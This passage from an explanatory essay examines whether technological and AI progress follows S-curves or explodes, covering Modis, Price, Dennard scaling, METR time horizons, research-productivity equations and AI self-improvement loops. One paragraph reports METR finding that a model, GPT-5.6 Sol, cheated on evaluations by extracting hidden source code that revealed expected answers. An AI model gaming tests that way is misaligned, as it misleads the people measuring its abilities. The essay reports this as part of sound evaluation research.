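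| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 8 | 52 | 54 | 55 |
| 12 | 288 | 388 | 403 |
| 16 | 749 | 2,297 | 2,981 |
| 20 | 957 | 6,878 | 22,026 |

After eight years, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes X by less than 5%. The population estimates behind the 1960 doomsday equation typically differed from its curve by 7%, so nobody could tell these three cases apart with data that rough. By year 12 the lower ceiling is easy to detect, but by then X has already risen 29% of the way to it.

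### Price and the growth of science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price applied S-curves to science in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He counted about ten scientific journals around 1750, a hundred around 1800, a thousand by 1850 and ten thousand by 1900. Tenfold growth every fifty years means a doubling about every fifteen. If the number of scientists doubles at that pace and a career lasts 45 years, about seven-eighths of all the scientists who have ever lived are alive at any given time. Price pointed out that this had been true for centuries, although people in the 1960s took it as a sign that their own age was unusual.

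Price also saw that it could not remain true, because two more tenfold increases, or another century of growth, would leave more scientists than people. He suggested that science had probably passed the midpoint of its S-curve in the 1940s or 1950s. An S-curve can only double after its midpoint, yet researchers now publish more than ten times as many papers a year as they did then. Papers are an imperfect measure of science, and much of the increase came from countries that had few scientists in Price's day, such as China. He was right that the growth had to slow, but at least for papers he put the midpoint far too early.

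### Modis and the last factor of ten

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster, uses S-curves to argue that there will be no singularity by the middle of this century. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he claims that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. He then estimates how much growth remains.

Modis estimates how much further a trend can grow from the "knee" of its curve, Kurzweil's term for the stage at which exponential growth begins to look explosive. Since the bend in an exponential depends only on the scale of the graph, Modis redefines the knee as the point where growth that still looks exponential begins to have a very serious impact on society. He thinks nobody could overlook a 15% gap between an S-curve and its exponential, which appears when growth reaches 13% of the ceiling. He also argues that growth below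 10% of its potential cannot matter much, just as a seedling is still small enough for a rabbit to eat. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, which gives a short version of the argument, he concludes that any trend near its knee can grow only another seven- to tenfold. His historical cases raise the upper limit to fourteenfold. He places the knee of American oil production in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses for personal transport and oil production had reached about 7% of its eventual total.

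The 13% figure follows from the mathematics, but it implies only that if nobody can see a bend yet, the ceiling is at least seven times the present level. It could just as well be seven million times. The case for a low ceiling depends entirely on the seedling argument, and computers are a counterexample. The processor in the original IBM PC of 1981 had 29,000 transistors, and that computer changed offices around the world. By 2023 Apple was selling a laptop processor with about three million times as many. A technology can matter a great deal while still far below its ceiling, because its effects depend on what people can already do with it.

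S-curves fitted to the same quantity over different periods can also give very different ceilings. Modis fitted one curve to world population since 1900, which was already bending, and another to population since the time of Christ. He puts the ceiling of the longer curve at 1.75 trillion people, about two hundred times the present population, reached around 2700. But he also says this curve had climbed 23% of the way to its ceiling by 2000, which would put the ceiling nearer 26 billion.

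Enough time has passed to check several of his other forecasts:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per processor | At most eight times the 2012 level | About thirty times by 2023 |
| Internet users | Ceilings of 72% in the US and about 67% in the EU, with a slow decade ahead worldwide | Above 90% in both; the world total more than doubled in the 2010s |
| US economic growth | Progressively slower from 2013 | About 2.5% a year in the next ten years, against 1.8% in the previous ten |
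| Windows | New versions at ever shorter intervals until the late 2020s | Windows 10 went six years without a successor, longer than Windows XP |
| Next world-changing milestone | 2033, then 2078 | Still open |

Modis's transistor forecast failed, even though growth did slow. He cited Intel's Poulson processor, which had 3.1 billion transistors in 2012, as evidence for his S-curve. Apple's M3 Max had 92 billion in 2023, far above his ceiling but below the roughly 140 billion that doubling every two years would have produced.

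The method has also worked. In the late 1980s, when some forecasters predicted a catastrophic number of American AIDS deaths, Modis fitted an S-curve to AIDS's share of all American deaths, and the curve levelled off at 2.3%. The share stopped rising at about that level in the mid-1990s, and better drugs then reduced it. An S-curve is more useful when the data already show a clear bend, or when a known limit, such as the size of the population at risk, constrains growth.

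Modis's milestone forecast is harder to judge. He collected lists of turning points in the history of the universe, such as the first cities and the printing press, and fitted both an S-curve and an exponential to the growing amount of change they brought. The exponential implied a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. That did not happen, but Kurzweil had never predicted it. Whether anything since 2012 ranks with the printing press is a matter of opinion. Modis himself suspected that milestones might seem to crowd together only because people remember recent events better.

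### Replacing one technology with the next

Kurzweil had already accepted that individual technologies follow S-curves. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, he argued that when one method nears its limit, another takes over and the overall trend continues. In the 1950s engineers made computers faster by shrinking vacuum tubes. When that stopped working, they turned to transistors, and then to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. The number of transistors on a chip covers only one stage of this sequence. Kurzweil preferred his earlier measure, computing speed per dollar, and said its growth had still not slowed. He dismissed Modis's examples of car accidents and AIDS as irrelevant because he had made no claim about them.

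Better software can also extend the trend. Kurzweil quotes the mathematician Martin Grötschel, who found that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

Modis answered that slow periods separate successive S-curves, and that the chain as a whole follows a larger S-curve. He cited Price's finding that chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves, which together formed one S-curve. But the number of stable elements is limited. Kurzweil agreed that physics limits computation, but estimated in 2012 that it could still improve by a factor of trillions. So the two men disagreed mainly about how high the larger curve rises.

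Suppose each new technology improves performance a hundredfold over ten years. If its successor is ready at once, performance grows by an average of 58% a year for as long as the chain lasts. If each successor arrives five years late, the average falls to 36%. Growth can also level off because successive improvements shrink. If each improvement is only the square root of the previous one, the gains are 100-fold, 10-fold, 3.2-fold and so on, and even an endless series of technologies would improve performance only 10,000-fold in total.

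*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a related result about the product of several S-curves whose midpoints are evenly spaced. Before any of the curves levels off, the product grows exponentially, and its growth rate is the sum of theirs. Each time one levels off, the growth rate falls by that curve's share, reaching zero after the last. To keep the growth rate constant, new S-curves would have to start as often as old ones level off.

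Nothing guarantees that a successor will arrive in time. American oil production peaked in 1970 and had fallen by about half by 2008. Drillers then began a new S-curve by combining horizontal wells with fracking, but production didn't pass its 1970 peak until 2018. Airliners moved from propellers to jets and, with Concorde, to supersonic flight, but no supersonic airliner has replaced Concorde since it retired in 2003. Computing is the usual example of a successful chain, but people chose it because it succeeded, so it is a poor basis for estimating the odds for other technologies.

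### Why processors stopped getting faster clocks

Even in computing, one important S-curve, processor clock speed, levelled off, and no curve of the same kind replaced it. Clock speed sets how many steps a processor can take each second. Between 1993 and 2004, the clock speed of Intel's fastest desktop processors rose from 66 million to 3.8 billion cycles a second, doubling about every two years.

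Engineers could raise it so quickly because of a rule that Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM published in 1974. The power a transistor uses when switching depends on its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), its voltage and its clock speed:

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

Suppose engineers shrink a transistor to 0.7 times its length and width and reduce its voltage in the same proportion. Its capacitance also falls to 0.7 times the old value, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared times switching speed, so it falls by about half (0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5). Twice as many of the smaller transistors fit on the same area, so the chip runs 40% faster and produces no more heat.

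The rule failed in the mid-2000s because engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. A transistor is a switch that leaks a small current even when it is off. Running it at a lower voltage means setting it to switch on at a lower voltage too, and each reduction of about a tenth of a volt in the switch-on voltage lets roughly ten times as much current leak. If the voltage stays the same while everything else shrinks, each transistor uses as much power as before, so fitting twice as many on the same area doubles the chip's heat.

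Two or three generations of rising clock speeds would have made chips too hot to cool at a reasonable cost. In 2004 Intel cancelled a Pentium 4 planned to run at 4 billion cycles a second. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop processor reached about 6.2 billion in short bursts, a gain of roughly 2.5% a year since 2004. Engineers could measure the temperature, and they stopped raising the speed before heat could destroy the chips.

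Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, runs at less than 2 billion cycles a second but has nearly 17,000 simple cores working in parallel. Extra cores help only if the work can be divided. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores can make it at most twenty times faster. Much of the arithmetic in AI is easy to divide, so AI kept gaining from new chips long after many ordinary programs had stopped getting much faster. Whether the chain of S-curves continued therefore depends on the task. Calculations per dollar kept improving, but programs that must run their steps in order missed most of the benefit.

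### Whether the AI curve is bending

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many AI tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It reports that the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This rate of about 16 points a year is slightly faster than the trend of 14 that Epoch measured from September 2024. As with chess ratings, a straight line on this index can correspond to exponential growth on another scale. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that a gain of about five points corresponds to a doubling of the length of tasks that AI systems complete with 80% success. At 14 points a year, that length would double about every four months.

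METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model has an even chance of completing, has grown at a similar pace. *METR Time Horizons* puts the increase at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a time horizon of about four minutes. METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it added to the chart in May 2026.

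Ge and his co-authors think the same data could show a curve that is about to level off. They fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was less than a tenth of the error for METR's exponential. But they measured errors in time, while METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of time. An error of 10% on a three-hour horizon therefore counted far more than an error of 100% on a four-minute one, so the result depended largely on the last few models. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested each curve on the data used to fit it.

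Later models have overtaken their simple S-curve. The curve's midpoint is June 2025, and it should level off at twice its level there. METR's estimates at the time put the time horizons of the leading models released just before and after that date at one and a half to two hours, so the ceiling should be three to four hours. In March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Even the lower end of the range for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours.

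Their more general argument still stands. They suggest that AI has grown along two S-curves, with improvements from larger models and more data levelling off in late 2024 just as developers began training models to reason step by step. They put the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026 and expect progress to level off unless there is another breakthrough of similar size. Like Kurzweil, they describe a chain of S-curves, but they don't assume that another curve will follow, and we cannot tell from the data whether one will.

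### When the test runs out before the ability does

Most AI tests give a score between 0% and 100%, so their results have to level off even if the systems keep improving. Suppose an AI system's ability rises by one unit every year, and its chance of answering a typical question correctly follows a logistic curve in ability. In successive years it might score 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The scores form an S-curve with a midpoint in the third year, but the system's ability has grown in a straight line. If the answer key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a perfect system would score 95%.

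Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, went from new to nearly saturated in six months. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it with supporting software that rival developers could not use, and 62.7% with neutral software. A far more capable successor could improve the higher score by only a tenth of a point. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, warned that saturating it does not prove general intelligence, because closed puzzles are much simpler than the real world.

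The time horizon was meant to avoid this problem because a length of time has no maximum, but METR still needs tasks long enough to measure it. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that its set contained few very long tasks, and that people had often guessed how long those took instead of measuring them. The 95% range for Opus 4.6 therefore ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that it may measure some models late or skip them, so a gap at the end of the chart does not mean progress has paused.

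The scale may also be uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks taking people two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking thirty. Moving from a horizon of three minutes to one of thirty is therefore much easier than moving from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why the relationship between time and difficulty should stay the same for longer tasks. Even if AI keeps improving at the same pace, the trend on the chart will slow if difficulty rises steeply beyond 30 hours, and accelerate if it rises slowly.

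Cheating makes the latest figures even harder to interpret. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and counts such attempts.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's evidence in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but the models did worse where success required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the results useful. Developers can train a model on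 coding problems by rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder for a task such as choosing a research topic. One kind of ability may therefore level off while another keeps growing, and a single curve could hide the difference.

### Forecasts of slowing and of acceleration

*METR Time Horizons* predicts that AI progress will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing. Developers could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly while it was a small part of the computing budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

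Naam argues that growth on real work is already slower than the charts imply. Using internal company data, he estimates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch index and METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those charts predict. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may give AI systems harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

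Some evidence also points to acceleration. METR spent eleven weeks studying data inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, a feedback loop examined in the next section. It saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth may have been unusually slow in the comparison period.

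Outsiders cannot check much of this evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

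Such predictions can date quickly. In January 2026 Cotra expected the longest time horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. Naam's 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so exponential growth could close it fairly soon. If the time horizon on real work also doubled every four months, it would reach the level implied by the charts in about 20 months. If it doubled only once a year, that would take about five years.

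## Whether self-improving technology slows down

METR attributed most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but better computers did not increase the number of engineers. If AI can also do the research, each improvement in AI adds to the effort that goes into the next one. Progress will then accelerate unless the difficulty of finding improvements grows faster than the effort.

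### The economists' equation

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this balance in 1995. Ord, who examines what it implies for AI, writes it as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and the constant δ sets how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some work on the same idea or spend their time coordinating.

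The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Economists call this "fishing out" because people catch the easy ideas first. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could improve technology by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.8, that annual rate falls by 43% each time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of researchers, this is the power-law growth equation with r equal to 1 − β. Since β is positive, r is below 1 and the growth rate keeps falling, although progress never quite stops. To keep the growth rate steady, a society needs more and more researchers:

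growth rate of technology = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of the number of researchers

If λ ÷ β is 0.5, for example, the number of researchers must grow by 4% a year for technology to grow by 2%. Jones suggested that population growth had supplied the extra researchers, and that better technology had helped support the larger population.

### How much harder ideas have become

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by measuring research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the time of their study as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s.

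They found the same pattern in farming and in individual companies. According to Chicago Booth, the number of researchers had to grow almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat, to make up for falling productivity. MIT Sloan reports their estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. The growing research effort explains how American growth stayed near 2% a year for so long while ideas became harder to find.

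Some economists object that the result depends on measuring progress in percentages. An essay published by the OECD gives the example of American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, research effort stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. Because each gain was added to a larger yield, the growth rate fell from 1.5% a year to 1%. Bloom and his co-authors would say that ideas had become harder to find, while a critic could say that the same effort kept producing the same gain.

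The disagreement is mostly about what "harder" means. In the equation, β = 1 when constant effort produces the same gain each year. Whichever definition of "harder" we use, the corn researchers did not produce exponential growth without an increase in their number.

### When AI supplies the research labour

Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people and now do all of it. The amount of research labour then depends on how much computing power they have, C, and how efficiently they use it, A:

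L = C × A

If their efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1−β) = δC^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, this is again the power-law equation, but now r = 1 + λ − β. The extra λ appears because each improvement supplies more research labour. Growth is explosive if λ is greater than β and fades if λ is smaller.

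As an illustration, let λ be 0.6 and let efficiency start at 1 and grow at 50% a year, as in the earlier examples:

| β | r | Growth rate after each doubling | Efficiency after nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | Falls by 13% | 25 |
| 0.6 | 1 | Stays the same | 90 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | Rises by 15% | 100,000 |

Growth would slow in all three cases if the number of human researchers were fixed. With AI researchers, it slows only in the first case, and in the third, efficiency becomes infinite in year ten.

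Falling research productivity therefore doesn't rule out an explosion. MIT Sloan puts the growth of chip density at 35% a year, and the 18-fold increase in chip researchers over about four decades, cited above, is 7% a year, so λ ÷ β for chips is about 5. If better chips supplied the labour for designing still better ones, r would be well above 1, even though research productivity has fallen sharply. For the US economy, research effort has to grow by 5.3% a year to sustain income growth of about 2%, so λ ÷ β is only about 0.4. Growth would fade there even if research labour rose in proportion to productivity. These rough calculations show why the answer can differ so much between technologies.

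The values for human researchers may also be wrong for AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, thought that a machine's productivity would grow much faster than its capacity. Human scientists can tell each other only a small part of what they know, but the parts of a large machine could share everything in detail. This would make λ greater than 1 in Jones's equation. But copies of one AI system might all try the same ideas, which would make λ smaller.

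Ord points out that the model describes an explosion in efficiency, not in intelligence. It keeps AI researchers at human level and only increases their number. He thinks it may understate what could happen, because AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But the model assumes that labour is the only thing that limits research.

### The slowest necessary task

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which programming takes 70, running experiments takes 25, and deciding what to try takes 5. If AI does the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 37 days. If AI does the programming instantly, the project still takes 30 days, which is only 3.3 times as fast as before. Any further speed-up has to come from running experiments or deciding what to try.

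In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues use this kind of limit to question Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Even if a machine could automate all AI research, new ideas might become harder to find, or the research might have to wait for something that intelligence cannot quickly supply.

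Experiments may be one bottleneck, because they need a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work that did not directly train a released model. AI labour could speed up progress a great deal if researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing them more carefully. Otherwise, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results. One study tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental computing in AI research, but its results were inconclusive.

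Better algorithms may also need bigger computers. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability is the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further adds nothing. Some evidence supports a milder dependence on computing power. Estimated progress in algorithms has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs and only 1.5-fold for small ones. But researchers may have concentrated on large runs because they expected computers to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well on smaller machines.

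Some technologies have little room to improve. If the software that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of the process it is good at and is then held back by the rest. The spurt could resume if AI learned to improve those parts too.

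Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples, meaning the easy improvements. An experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives some idea of how hard the remaining improvements are. Contestants have made the training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements. The Decoder reports METR's estimate that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. This estimate is very uncertain, since it rests on interviews with two contestants and the judgement of an AI model. METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 to work on a version that people had already improved 78 times, and the models made only small contributions.

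Progress could also accelerate on only some tasks. A computer can often check whether a new algorithm is faster, so a feedback loop could improve algorithms very quickly without making AI much better at work that is hard to judge. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the previous three years.

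Money can remove some of these bottlenecks. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which companies can spend on computers and data. This second feedback loop is slower, because chips and data centres take time to build. The computing power used to train AI has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but the loop may not last, because spending on AI cannot keep growing much faster than the economy.

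A bottleneck of this kind slows the loop without damaging anything, as drag slows an engine. Whether it slows the loop enough depends on how easily people or AI systems can find a way round it.

### How long one loop takes

The equations so far assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, developers must design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time. He compares it to the delay in audio feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker 30 metres apart. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. People often don't notice such short steps, but the steps in AI research can last months or years.

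With this delay, A stays finite at every date. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows each year by its own square. If the gains fed back continuously, A would become infinite after one year. If they feed back only once a year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million after five loops and ten trillion after six. That is extraordinarily fast, but only a finite number of loops fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount.

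To reach infinity at a finite date, a process has to go round the loop infinitely many times before then. Ord proves that this requires two things:

1. The generation times must shrink so quickly that all of them together add up to a finite time.
2. The gains must add up to infinity.

Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the first loop takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit, so A never becomes infinite, however much each loop adds. If the loop times shrink even slightly faster than this, A can become infinite even though each loop adds less than the one before.

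Any minimum generation time therefore rules out a mathematical singularity. If every loop takes at least three months, at most forty fit into a decade. Ord thinks such a minimum very likely exists, so he expects even explosive growth in AI to remain finite.

### Solomonoff's series with a minimum

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described an early version of this kind of explosion. In Ord's simplified account, AI supplies all the labour for making computers faster. Computing speed first doubles in two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

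Now suppose, as an illustration, that no doubling can take less than three months:

| Year | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |
| 8 | – | 2.1 million |

Without a minimum doubling time, the series has no value after year four, which is why the dashes appear. With the minimum, every doubling after year 3.5 takes three months, so speed grows exponentially from then on, by a factor of 16 a year. A minimum of one month would allow about 4,000-fold growth a year, and a minimum of one year would allow only a doubling.

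The three-month minimum removes the infinity but doesn't delay large gains by much. Computers become a million times as fast after 7.75 years, instead of about two minutes before the end of year four. Vinge's kind of technological singularity doesn't require an infinity, so the minimum might postpone it by only a few years.

The series also leaves out the growing difficulty of research. If each doubling took twice as much research as the last, the faster researchers would only keep pace, and every doubling would take two years. If each took three times as much, the doublings would take 2, 3 and 4.5 years, and growth would slow. The number of chip researchers rose 18-fold over about twenty doublings, or only about 15% more research for each. At that rate the series would still reach infinity, after about 4.7 years instead of four. However, chip makers also need more capital and new factories,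 and factories take time to build no matter how fast researchers think.

In his own, more detailed calculation, Solomonoff assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and would halve every two once AI had doubled the size of the computer science community. If a year's spending could at first buy AI equal to the whole human community, the equations reached infinity after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it took 11 years, and with a hundredth it took 21.5. Solomonoff expected a real gain of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years, though he did not take the infinity literally.

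### From human pace to machine pace

Ord describes how an intelligence explosion might unfold if generation times have a minimum and capability has a ceiling. At first people do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

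Progress is super-exponential only during the transition from human pace to machine pace, which lasts three and a half years in the example with a three-month minimum. The proportional growth rate then reaches its maximum and stops rising, long before progress ends.

This sequence assumes that each loop improves capability by a constant percentage. If each loop instead adds a constant amount, growth will be linear once the loops reach their minimum generation time. If the percentage keeps rising, growth can stay super-exponential without becoming infinite.

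Nobody knows how short the minimum generation time is, and it differs from one kind of improvement to another. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and that improving the main training process takes months. In seconds, an AI system can rewrite the software that guides its own work, but the gains will probably soon run out if the model underneath stays the same. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

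He also warns against taking much comfort from the absence of a singularity. If AI made research just ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress.

### Measuring the loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI research has reached the point of self-sustaining acceleration, where progress would speed up even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. They multiply the strengths of the steps in the loop:

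return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

If the product is greater than 1, each improvement leads to a larger one and growth accelerates. If it is less than 1, the effect of each improvement dies away.

The return to research is λ ÷ β from Jones's equation. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, which gives an estimated return of 1. Data on past models imply that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is used here to measure capability. The loop is self-sustaining if one extra point raises research effort by at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%.

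They estimate that each point has actually raised productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to programmers was still unclear. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. The gain would have had to be roughly tenfold to meet the threshold.

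At 9%, the strength of the loop is about 0.6. Such a loop cannot sustain acceleration by itself, but it can still speed up progress. An initial gain of 1% leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before is therefore compatible with a loop below the threshold.

The 9% is probably too high. It comes from a survey in which engineers judged their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated it. Labour is also only one part of research. If salaries make up a third of the cost, as one estimate for 2024 suggests, a fourfold gain in labour would raise total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

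But the 9% threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated may also be too high. They cite another estimate, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. Inputs may have grown faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI programmers had grown 100-fold in six months.

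The average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write entire files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company reports that its engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, compared with 50% for models from 2025. Lines of code measure activity more than progress, since AI can write long programs that add little. Technical workers in a broader METR survey estimated their gain at only 1.4 to 2 times, and those figures, like Anthropic's, are self-reported.

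OpenAI's researchers are also using AI more heavily. A company chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise in late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. We can't tell from the chart how much more the researchers discovered.

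If Naam is right that AI has improved much more slowly on OpenAI's real research tasks than on the standard tests, the tests overstate how much each new model adds to research. The loop would then be weaker than the scores suggest.

Watching the pace of progress won't settle the matter either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that an AI system can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and that a system can progress very fast without passing it. Companies that share their improvements could also form a self-amplifying loop together when none of them has one alone. A loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it as research becomes harder.

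In a note for METR (2026), two members of Cunningham's group call their calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Forecasters also disagree. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. His forecast is about full automation, which would not guarantee acceleration if experiments or computing power limited the loop.

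Companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. They could also give randomly chosen teams different amounts of each and compare the results. As a cheaper first step, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

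## How speed could lead to collapse

An engine's rim bursts because the stress in it rises with the square of its speed. For accelerating technology to destroy a society in the same way, fast change would have to strain something that can break. Researchers have proposed several ways this could happen, from overused resources to dangerous inventions.

### Limits that people notice too late

A limit can end growth gently only if people respond to it in time. Suppose, as an illustration, that a region pumps more groundwater every year, and that people take 20 years to notice they have passed the sustainable rate and to cut back. If pumping grows by 2% a year, it will be 1.5 times the sustainable rate by then. If it grows by 7% a year, it will be four times that rate. For continuous growth:

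peak use ÷ sustainable use = e^(growth rate × delay)

Fast growth makes the overshoot worse, but halving the delay helps as much as halving the growth rate.

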